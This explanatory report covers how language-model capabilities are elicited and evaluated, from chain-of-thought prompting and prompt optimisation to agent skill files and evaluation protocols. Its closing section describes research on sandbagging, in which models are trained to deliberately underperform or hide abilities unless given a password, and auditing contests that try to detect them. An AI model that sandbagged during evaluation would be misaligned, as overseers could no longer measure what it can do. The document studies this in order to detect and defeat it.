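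The claim to be first is strong for prompting. The tweets predate every paper in the table, and nobody has produced an earlier example of a large general-purpose model solving problems this way. The claim fails for written reasoning by neural networks in general, because Ling and colleagues' work came earlier. "Invented" is also a slightly odd word, since the players found a way to bring out an ability GPT-3 already had. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes chains of thought as "half-discovered", which seems more accurate.

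The papers' citations only partly support the claim that researchers copied the players. Kojima and colleagues took one of their 16 test phrases from Reynolds and McDonell, who had cited the player kleptid. That phrase scored 72.2% on MultiArith, not far behind "Let's think step by step". But Wei and colleagues, whose paper made the method famous, trace the idea to Ling and colleagues and to later work on intermediate steps, such as the scratchpad paper. That history is plausible on its own, since replacing fine-tuning with a few examples in the prompt was a natural thing to try after GPT-3.

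Citations can't fully settle the matter. Researchers may have seen the posts, or heard about them secondhand, without thinking to cite an anonymous screenshot. Gwern reports that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the finding widely. But he also reports that several groups rediscovered the trick. If so, it can't have been very hard to find, which makes independent discovery at Google more plausible.

Calling it "just copying" also leaves out most of what happened afterwards. Developers went on to train models to reason, which they could not have learned to do from the players' posts.

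### What a screenshot can prove

A posted success is evidence that a model can do a task, but it gives very little information about how often the model succeeds. AI Dungeon let players discard a passage and generate another, so a player who knew the right answer could keep trying until it appeared. The screenshot would then show something like pass@k (at least one success in k attempts), with k unknown.

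Repeated tries could make even direct answers look good. If GPT-3 had a 29.2% chance of getting a particular multiplication problem right without any steps, a player who tried five times would have about an 82% chance of seeing the right answer at least once.

A correct answer with correct working is more convincing than the answer alone, because every line has to be right. But if the player chose the steps or corrected a mistake along the way, the player did some of the arithmetic.

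Players also had failures. One player offered a character $1,000 to learn to balance parentheses, and also tried characters the game described as mathematicians. Usually the game just wrote that the character had put the correct answer on the blackboard. When the player asked a character called Bob how many letters there are in "apple", Bob answered six. The game then wrote that the player nodded, told Bob he was right and gave him the money. A language model writing a story can easily write that a character succeeded, whether or not they did, and anyone who collected only the successes would have had a poor idea of what GPT-3 could do.

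The papers counted every attempt on a fixed set of problems. Wei and colleagues also tested whether extra text alone produced the gain, and had different people write the worked examples to check whether it depended on one person's style. By testing models of different sizes on many kinds of task, they and later researchers found where written steps helped and where they didn't. Even honest players could not have shown this with any number of screenshots from one model.

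The players deserve credit for first showing that prompting for steps could work, and the researchers for establishing when it works and by how much. A history that starts with Wei and colleagues omits the players' contribution, and Reisner's summary omits the researchers'.

### How long an ability can stay hidden

The AI researcher Samuel Bowman argues in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) that a public model may have important abilities nobody has found yet, since people discovered only after GPT-3's release that it could benefit from chain of thought. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, calls this an interesting case study in AI risk. He counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the one by Wei and colleagues (it was actually 20) and suggests that it may not be possible to test a model's abilities reliably before release.

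Matuschak makes this argument without mentioning the players' posts, which change it. Somebody had described the ability in public within about seven weeks of the GPT-3 paper, so it wasn't unknown for the full 19 months. Most of the remaining delay was the time that published research took to catch up with users. That problem has different remedies from the problem of an ability nobody has found, because evaluators could have read about this one in the tweets.

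Bowman's inference still holds after the correction, because hobbyists came across the method seven weeks after the paper, too late for a test before release. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 on arithmetic and recorded a low score for multiplication, but missed the method. Bowman claims only that a released model *may* have undiscovered abilities, and one case is enough to show that this can happen.

Most of Kojima and colleagues' headline results come from text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 with further training, so they don't make clear how much the original model could do. On the original GPT-3, "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on MultiArith from 3.3% to 19.7%. Worked examples that included reasoning raised it to 44.3%. The 2020 model could therefore do a good deal more than its direct answers showed, but much of the gain that people associate with the phrase depended on OpenAI's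 later training.

One case also isn't enough to establish how common hidden abilities are, and chain of thought is probably unusual. Written steps let a model do more computation on thousands of tasks, whereas most wording tricks have raised scores by a few points at best. Hidden abilities also seem more common than they are because people forget the many tricks that didn't work.

Other cases, such as Project Naptime's scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo, make it reasonable to expect more surprises. But nobody has counted the models that people searched thoroughly without finding anything, so we can't estimate how likely the next surprise is.

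This history gives evaluators a reason to retry failed methods. In early 2021, a tester with a small model would have correctly found that written solutions made it worse at mathematics. The same test on a model a hundred times larger could have given the opposite result. A record of which prompts don't help is therefore reliable only for the models they were tested on, and evaluators need to retest at least some of the failed prompts on each new model.

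## How elicitation methods are found and shared now

Players of a text adventure game discovered step-by-step prompting in 2020 by trial and error. Users still find methods this way, and researchers, AI companies and automatic search programs now find them too. People share many of these methods in files written for coding agents, which are models connected to software that lets them edit and run code. In most controlled tests, these files made little difference to whether the agents completed their tasks.

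### Four ways to find a method

Users mostly find methods while doing other work. The instruction file of opshin, a compiler project, contains a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which somebody presumably learned while running the tests. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt on average without this file and 2.44 times with it. Khatri noticed the difference only when looking for an explanation of shorter running times, and it comes from a handful of tasks, so it is a plausible example rather than a firm result.

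Researchers can start from a theory of how models work, as Leviathan and colleagues did in 2025 when they tested repeating the whole prompt. They also compared repetition with padding of the same length, which a user who had found the trick by accident would probably not have done.

Developers test their own products, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it changed GPT-5.6 Sol's two memory settings for the ARC-AGI-3 games.

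The fourth way is automatic search, in which a program tries many prompts on questions with known answers. A 2025 program called GEPA used this method to turn a one-sentence prompt into a long set of instructions.

### How prompt optimisation works

Automatic search for better prompts, or prompt optimisation, usually follows a loop:

1. A model proposes one or more prompts.
2. The program tries each prompt on a set of examples and scores the answers.
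3. It shows the scores, or the failures, to a model.
4. That model writes revised prompts, and the program tests them in turn.
5. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best score.

The loop changes only the prompt, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, an early version from Google DeepMind. OPRO showed a model the earlier prompts in order of score, along with a few example questions, and asked for a prompt that would score higher. It collected up to eight new prompts at each step. The table shows how accurately PaLM 2-L, a Google model of the time, answered GSM8K questions with the best phrase from each of four prompt-writing models, and with three baselines.

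| Phrase | Source | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (no phrase) | Baseline | 34.0 |
| Let's work this out in a step by step way … (shortened) | Earlier automatic search | 58.8 |
| Let's think step by step. | Kojima and colleagues | 71.8 |
| Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking to quickly and accurately decipher the answer. | GPT-4 | 74.5 |
| A little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach will help us … (shortened) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.5 |
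| Break this down. | PaLM 2-L | 79.9 |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | PaLM 2-L, instruction-tuned | 80.2 |

The two baselines that ask for steps mean nearly the same thing, but their scores differ by 13 points, so the best wording for this model would have been hard to guess. There is also no sign that telling the model to take a deep breath helped, since "Break this down." scored almost the same.

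The method needs a capable model to write the prompts. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which repeated the procedure with Llama 2 models, reports limitations when small models write them.

If a model answers 391 to the bakery problem, the score shows only that the answer was wrong, while the written reasoning shows that the model did not subtract the rolls sold. A revised prompt could then tell it to check that it has used every number in the question. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) bases its search for better prompts on this kind of written evidence.

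GEPA divides its examples into a feedback set and a validation set. In each round, it runs one existing prompt on a small batch from the feedback set and collects the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any error messages. Another model reads these and rewrites the prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same batch, GEPA tests it on the whole validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates. At the end, it returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

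To choose which prompt to revise next, GEPA first finds the prompts with the highest score on each validation example. It discards any that another prompt matches or beats on every example, then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those with the top score on more examples. A prompt that solves a few unusually hard problems can therefore contribute to later versions even if its average score is mediocre.

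GEPA improved a prompt in a system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents twice. The original instruction for writing the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version instructs the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A person can read and check these lessons, which would be much harder if training had stored them in the weights.

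Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on six tasks with Qwen3-8B. GEPA did 6% better on average and up to 20% better, with up to 35 times fewer attempts at the tasks. GRPO had 24,000 attempts, but they note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands, so GRPO might have caught up with more training. GEPA also beat MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser, with an overall gain of 13% to MIPROv2's 5.6%.

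### Models that write scaffolds

A model can also write a whole scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. Each builder got 195 questions with answers, taken from four theory-of-mind benchmarks, and could write any program around the weaker model. The researchers then ran the finished scaffolds on 3,900 questions. Judging by the totals, these seem to include the original 195, which are too few to affect the results much.

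| Model and scaffold | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no scaffold | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.4, no scaffold | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffolds it wrote itself (6 runs) | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, all model-written scaffolds (57 runs) | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffolds by GPT-5.5 (6 runs) | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best single run | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold designed by people | 93.9 |

Every scaffold helped GPT-5.4-mini, and most helped it more than switching to the larger GPT-5.4 would have. Builders that reasoned longer wrote better scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.7's scaffolds averaged 71.1% at low reasoning effort and 85.6% at the highest setting. How often a builder checked its work on the sample questions was almost unrelated to the final score.

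Many scaffolds left little for GPT-5.4-mini to do. On BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, the answer often depends on whether a character saw something change, and the builders turned this into rules. In the runs that recorded how each answer was produced, code or fixed rules answered about 94% of BigToM questions. One of Opus's runs scored 87.9% with code answering practically every question on all four benchmarks. That score shows how well Opus can program, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5.4-mini had a hidden ability. The distinction matters a great deal to someone trying to measure the smaller model, though it may not matter to a company with thousands of similar questions to answer.

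Scaffolds can also lower the accuracy of a model that already does well. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.1% without scaffolds and 87.1% on average with scaffolds from five builders. But its accuracy fell in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, mostly where it had already been high.

### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

Anyone who tries many prompts and keeps the highest scorer will tend to overestimate it. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts on 100 questions each. Every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%, and the scores vary independently. By the formula for the standard error, each score is typically about 4.6 points away from the truth. On average, the highest of 50 such scores is about 2.25 standard errors too high:

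70% + 2.25 × 4.6 ≈ 80%

All 50 prompts are equally good, but the winner appears to be 10 points better than the others. This error would be about 7 points with only ten prompts, and about 3 points with 50 prompts and 1,000 questions each.

Testers normally use the same questions for every prompt, so the scores are not fully independent. An unusually easy set of questions raises all the scores without favouring any one prompt. If half of the variance in the scores is shared, the winner's expected advantage falls from 10 points to about 7.

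A tester can correct the error by picking the winner on one set of questions and scoring it on another, held-out set. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so on average the winner of the 50 equal prompts will score 70% on the held-out questions. This removes the bias but not the noise, and with only 100 held-out questions, a single result could still easily be 5 points too high or too low. The correction also works only once, because if the tester dislikes the result and tests another prompt on the same held-out questions, those questions become part of the search.

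Selection error is sometimes small. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the best score on the sample questions exceeded the final score by 2.1 points on average, and by 4.8 points for GPT-5.5's scaffolds. The builders typically tested only about five times, and the differences between good and bad scaffolds were much larger than the noise. However, the 91.2% in the table is the highest of 57 final scores, so the 87.5% average for GPT-5.5 better predicts how its next scaffold would score.

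The OPRO table also lists the phrases with the highest test scores, which makes the figures a little too high. But with GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the standard error is about 1.1 points here, so this selection can't explain most of the 8-point lead over "Let's think step by step."

Rankings from small tests have a similar weakness. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they identified the parts of a prompt, using at most 22 prompts per model. He then repeatedly resampled those prompts and ranked the models again each time. The lowest-ranked model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the top model stayed first in only 68%.

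### How methods travel

Each channel for sharing elicitation methods tends to leave out part of the evidence. The table describes these tendencies, but individual posts or papers can be better or worse.

| Channel | What it usually preserves | What it usually loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forums and social media | The wording, often with one success | The model version, the failures and the baseline |
| Developers' guides | Wording that suits current products | Test scores and advice that didn't work |
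| Open repositories | Exact prompts and code, with later changes | Reasons for each choice and abandoned attempts |
| Instruction and skill files | Text that an agent can use immediately | The model it helped and results without the file |
| Papers | The model version, the baseline and the number of attempts | Time, and sometimes any chance of repeating the test |
| Training data | The behaviour | The original prompt, its source and its test results |

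Someone who shares "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" as a tip will probably not mention that it scored highest in a search for prompts on PaLM 2-L. People who see only the tip won't know that a plain three-word prompt worked equally well in the same search.

Papers keep more of this information, but it goes out of date. Sarkar accessed his eight models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Nobody can now repeat his study as he designed it, even though he recorded the model versions and published the raw outputs.

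Training data is the least visible way elicitation methods spread. Once developers train models on worked solutions, users get step-by-step reasoning without knowing that it was a prompting method. They also can't tell which examples taught the model to do it.

Files for coding agents have spread especially fast. An instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in a project's repository, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with such a file, although the format was only introduced in August 2025. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference material. The agent first sees a short description of each skill and opens the full text if it seems relevant. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026)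 reports that the website Skills.sh listed about 90,000 skills in early 2026 and more than 1.55 million by September.

### Do instruction files help?

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of coding agent and model on real programming tasks. They took 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had added instruction files, and 300 from well-known projects without instruction files. Each agent worked with no instruction file, with one it had generated using the command recommended by the agent's developer or, on the 138 tasks, with the project's existing file.

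The existing files raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others, which could also be chance. But the existing files did significantly better than the generated ones. Costs rose by 20% to 23% with generated files and by up to 19% with existing ones.

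The agents followed their instruction files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and when it wasn't mentioned, they used it fewer than 0.01 times. Agents with instruction files also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Many instruction files include an overview of the project, as agent developers recommend, but agents with such files did not find the relevant code in fewer steps.

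Khatri's smaller study had similar results. It compared no file, the full file, and a set of shorter documents that the agent could look up when needed. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its attempts with no file and 55.6% with either the full file or the documents. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 58.8% with no file, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the documents. With 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the study would probably have missed a moderate effect. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference.

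Khatri examined attempts that had narrowly failed and found that the agents usually had the information they needed about the project but wrote faulty code or chose the wrong design. In one task, an agent had to refresh login tokens before they expired but instead wrote code that retried after a failure, a mistake that no instruction file describing the project would have fixed.

Studies disagree about whether AGENTS.md files make agents more efficient. Lulla and colleagues, whose work Khatri reviews, found that the files reduced running time and output, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. Khatri suggests that the results differ because a task that is borderline for one agent can be trivial or impossible for another. This may partly explain the disagreement, but Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs with agents from three companies.

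All these tests measure how many tasks the agent solves. But a team may write an instruction file to make the agent follow the team's naming rules or use its preferred tools, and the file could do that without helping the agent solve more tasks.

### Do skills help?

Skills have produced both much larger gains and clear losses. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with skills that experts had selected for 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work. The average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and scaffold rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, perhaps because models have already learned a lot about software.

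When three of the agents wrote their own skills before starting, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, and sometimes the instructions were wrong but stated with confidence.

The 16.6-point average probably overstates how much a typical skill helps. While the benchmark was being built, reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, also found three tasks in which a skill contained scoring requirements that the task description left out. One task required a map distance within 10 metres of a reference value, but only the skill named the map projection that produced that value. Skills raised the average score on these three tasks from 5.0% to 79.6%. Excluding those tasks only reduces the average gain in Zhang and Long's version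 of the data from 18.7 to 16.1 points.

Han and colleagues tested 98 public skills for software engineering and got a very different result. They wrote ten tasks to suit each skill and ran every task with and without the skill on four combinations of agent and model. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no significant effect. With 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about five significant results, so these six need confirmation.

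The largest gain, 17.7 points in the share of checks passed, came from a skill for viper, a library that loads configuration settings. A convincing explanation is that without the skill, half of the runs never used viper, which the tasks expected. The largest loss was 17.0 points, from a skill with code templates that agents copied even when the task gave different instructions.

Han and colleagues also report that 40 of the 98 skills helped in one scaffold and hurt in another with the same model, and conclude that a skill's value depends on the configuration. But if most skills have almost no effect, noise alone would make about half of them appear to help in one scaffold and hurt in another.

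*Signal or Noise?* (2026) reports that, in web development, skills on average lowered success within two attempts by 1.3% to 4.2% across four models and raised token costs by 72% to 394%. The study also tested an irrelevant skill of the same length, a control that the other studies lacked. In some models, the irrelevant skill caused most of the same loss, so the extra text was the main problem. In others, length made no difference and the skill's content caused the loss.

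Zhang and Long found no clear gain from a simple rule for loading skills selectively, which leaves a skill out if the agent already scores at least 80% without it. On recorded SkillsBench runs, the rule at first appeared to beat always loading skills by 2.9 points. But it still appeared to gain 4.5 points after they shuffled the labels showing which runs had used a skill, so that skills could have no effect. When they scored the rule only on runs that hadn't been used to decide whether to load the skill, the gain was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 0.9.

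This is the same selection error as with the 50 prompts. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without a skill. It has about a 34% chance of passing three runs in a row without the skill. When that happens, the rule leaves the skill out, and the evaluation records a score of 100% from those same three runs. On average, this raises the measured score by about 10 points, even though the skill has no effect on the task.

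### Advice that spread and advice that held up

Popular advice tends to be general, which makes it easy to pass on. Guides from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourage users to assign the model a role, according to Knowledge at Wharton, but expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy in tests of six models. Agent developers recommend project overviews and provide commands that generate instruction files, but neither the overviews nor the generated files helped in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests.

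The more successful advice tells the agent something specific it would otherwise miss, such as which library to use or how long the tests take. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a short, project-specific command may be worth its length because it prevents failed attempts. Such advice rarely becomes well known, because a warning about opshin's test suite, for example, is useless to anyone working on another project.

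Some general methods also still work, within limits. Writing out steps helps models on mathematics problems they would otherwise answer directly, and repeating the prompt helps many models that don't reason first. Both methods have known mechanisms, which help predict where they will stop working.

Nobody knows how much of this applies to private practice, because there is no census of the prompts and files that companies use internally. Public counts show how many files exist but not how many people use them, so the 1.55 million skills on one website could include many that nobody has opened. Developers also keep some of their methods private. These may be better than the public ones, because developers can test prompts on far more real requests than outsiders can, but outsiders can't tell without published comparisons.

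## How evaluators choose, check and report elicitation

The elicitation methods that evaluators usually choose have changed since 2020. On many benchmarks, they moved from asking for direct answers to prompting for step-by-step reasoning, and some now report scores at several levels of reasoning effort. The right method depends on what the evaluator wants to claim about the model.

### How the usual test conditions changed

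When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in September 2020, they put up to five solved questions before each test question. They counted the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the model wrote no reasoning.

Evaluators adopted step-by-step prompting for arithmetic tests before knowledge tests. Google reported PaLM's results with this method on GSM8K, an arithmetic test, in April 2022, about two months after Wei and colleagues, who also worked at Google, published it. OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 used chains of thought for GSM8K and direct answers for MMLU, a knowledge test, in the same table.

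| Where the method appeared | Date | Approximate delay since its publication (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step examples for GSM8K in the PaLM report | April 2022 | 2 |
| Step-by-step examples for GSM8K in the GPT-4 report | March 2023 | 14 |
| Majority voting in Gemini Ultra's headline MMLU score | December 2023 | 21 |
| A step-by-step instruction in simple-evals, OpenAI's public testing software | April 2024 | 23 |
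| Step-by-step examples in MMLU Pro | June 2024 | 28 |

These are prominent examples, and other testers may have adopted some of the methods sooner. Testers' long delay on knowledge tests did little harm while they were using MMLU, because written steps add little on most of its questions. In the paper that introduced MMLU Pro, written steps raised GPT-4o's score by about 1.5 points on MMLU and about 19 points on MMLU Pro.

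Scores at different levels of computation appeared much faster, because developers controlled both the models and the first published results. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 included a graph of competition mathematics scores against computation. Three months later, ARC Prize published two scores on its first benchmark for OpenAI's o3, 75.7% and 87.5%. The higher score took 172 times as much computation.

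Official advice followed more slowly. Twenty-two months after o1's release, NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which tells evaluators to report the effort setting alongside their results.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

In December 2023, Google announced that its new model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. The two scores came from different methods. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's score, which was for direct answers after five examples. Gemini wrote 32 chains of thought for each question, and if enough of them agreed, Google's program returned the most common answer. Otherwise, it returned the answer the model gave without reasoning.

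Google's technical report also compared the models under matching conditions.

| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers after five examples | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 32 chains of thought, with a direct answer if they disagreed | 90.0 | 87.3 |

Gemini trailed by 2.7 points with the first method and led by 2.7 with the second. The headline lead of 3.6 points therefore came from comparing scores obtained with different methods, though a careful reader could work this out from the technical report.

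The same method may not suit both models equally. A plain vote over 32 chains gave Gemini only 85.0%, and falling back on its direct answer when the chains disagreed added five points. GPT-4 did about as well with the plain vote as with the fallback. Google's figures support the claim that Gemini could score higher with this method, but not that it was the better model in general.

NAAIMES recommends that evaluators comparing models always score the answers in the same way, but choose whether to use the same prompts and settings depending on the question. If they want to know what each model can do, they may need different prompts, because a prompt that works badly for one model reveals little about that model's capabilities.

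### A test from baseline to report

Evaluators now have fairly detailed procedures for choosing these prompts and settings. The steps below combine the NAAIMES guidance, AISI's protocol and the March 2024 guidelines from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own (METR, 2024). Suppose a team has 100 tasks for testing a new agent.

The team first sets a baseline for judging every later change. METR's minimum is a scaffold that lets the model reason in writing, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its context. The model should also have had some fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools. METR advises running the whole procedure on a familiar reference model as well, because a surprisingly low score would suggest a fault in the procedure.

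The team then runs a pilot on two to five tasks and reads what the model wrote. It can also compare early results with published scores. A large difference may mean that the company running the model has compressed its weights or set it up wrongly, which would lower every later score too.

The pilot usually reveals obvious failures. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with the model's ability and one simple fix would work on nearly any task. For instance, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit its answer without checking it when most of its token budget is left. An attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot such a failure, and the model should err in the same direction each time. Always assuming tasks are easier than they are is a spurious failure, but a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes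 underestimates their difficulty probably has a real limit on its ability.

METR's other two categories of failure are harder to fix. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. Fixing a "tradeoff" failure may do harm elsewhere. For example, if a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

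The team then improves its prompts and scaffold, using only the tasks set aside for tuning. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, which the team shouldn't look at until tuning is finished. Keeping the final tasks separate prevents the selection error that comes from choosing the best of many prompts, but it leaves our team with only about 25 of them. If the agent's true success rate is 60%, the standard error is about 9.8 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks split the same way, it would be about 3 points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more, so a team with plenty of tasks can keep a larger share for the final test.

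Under METR's rule, a team can stop tuning only after it has dealt with every spurious failure. It must also have either addressed all the major types of failure, or addressed the five biggest causes and found that new ones keep appearing.

In the final run, METR lets evaluators either repair a spurious failure and run the task again, or count it as a success. These options can give different scores. Suppose the agent completes 10 of 25 tasks, and five of its 15 failures are spurious. The unadjusted score is 40%. If the team repairs the five and two then succeed, the score is 48%, and if it counts all five as successes, the score is 60%. The highest figure is defensible as a cautious estimate of what the agent could do with a little more elicitation work, but it would be misleading in an advertisement.

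METR also lists warning signs. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task suggest that the task is ambiguous or that the software sometimes crashes. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final tasks suggests that the team has fitted its scaffold too closely to the tuning tasks. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the total score, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the test, because a developer may want a dangerous ability to look weaker than it is.

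The report should explain every final run that fell short. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and recommends that another team later try to do so. NAAIMES wants a record of the settings the team tried and dropped, with reasons, as well as full logs and the exact model version. AISI researchers share negative results with one another so that they don't repeat failed experiments. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that readers can't tell from a pass rate alone how much more engineering effort would improve the score. A record of how the score changed with each round of tuning gives them some indication.

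These procedures are less tested than their detail suggests. When METR published its guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation by them, and it described them as "informed and reasoned guesses only". Outside evaluators also often lack the time and access to follow every step. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can often only send prompts and read responses, so they cannot fine-tune the model.

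### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Sorting failures into METR's categories can be difficult even for simple puzzles. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

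Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of discs. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help. The researchers took these results as a sign of basic limits in how the models reason.

Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had caused many of the failures. Solving a tower of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. At ten tokens per move, 13 discs would take about 82,000 tokens, which is more than some models' limit of 64,000. A second puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that held three, but the scorer counted each response as a failure.

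When Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves, they did well on puzzle sizes they had supposedly failed. The trials were informal, and the request was also easier, because the standard program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues retested models on both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published in July 2025. Models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, so the earlier failures came from a fault in the test. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight discs, even when they could give the moves in smaller portions. Eight discs take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the token limit can't explain this result.

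The later runs didn't settle why the models fail at eight discs. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, its chance of completing all 255 is

0.99^255 ≈ 8%

At 99.9% per move, the chance rises to about 77%. A model could therefore know the method and still fail almost every time. The test is good evidence about whether these models, all from 2025 or earlier, could carry out a long procedure in writing without a mistake. To find out whether a model can solve the puzzle, an evaluator should let it write and run the program.

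### Testing elicitation on models that hide an ability

When a model fails, evaluators normally can't check whether better elicitation would have worked. Researchers get round this by building models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to do well on a task only if the prompt contained a password. For each problem x, the training data contained two kinds of example:

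x → answer from a weak model

password + x + password → answer from a strong model

In one experiment, researchers trained a programming model with 7 billion weights to imitate a much weaker model with 1 billion unless it was given a password. They then tried to recover its full ability without the password. They knew how well it did with the password, so they could measure how much of that ability each method recovered.

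Fine-tuning on good solutions worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked performance on others, even some that had a different password.

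The quality of the example solutions mattered more than their number. If many were wrong, adding more examples never fully restored performance. Reinforcement learning could often recover most of the ability without good examples, as long as the researchers could recognise a good answer and the model's first attempts weren't too poor.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the test more realistic by turning it into a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during testing by underperforming on certain tasks. The second team had to identify which ones. To mislead the second team, the first also gave the models harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

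In the first phase, the second team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that weren't. In the second phase, it could also fine-tune the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test nevertheless restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That uncertainty matters to someone investigating deception, but an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score in either case.

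Training on other tests, on which the models had not been sandbagging, didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking one ability can unlock another, but their training examples showed the model something it had learned to hide. A model that already answers a test honestly has nothing to unlock there, so the two findings need not conflict.

Later work has tried to make the hidden ability harder to reach. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a second kind of model, which has learned to change its internal activity as well as its answers when the password is absent. The method under test can't use the password, because an evaluator who knew it would have no need for elicitation. Instead, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's response, which recovered part of the ability and gave them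 something to compare with the model's normal behaviour.

#### Artificial and natural cases

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) also relies on models that researchers trained to hide an ability, and it's uncertain how far results from such models apply to others. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of goals it acquired in training. But a model that had to reason about how to fail might reveal its plan in its chain of thought, whereas one trained directly to underperform doesn't need to write out a plan.

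An ability can also stay hidden without any deception. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* lists such cases as "more boring failures". For example, a model may do a task best with a strategy no human would use, so training it to imitate people could make it worse. If the model is better at the task than any person, there may also be no good examples to train on.

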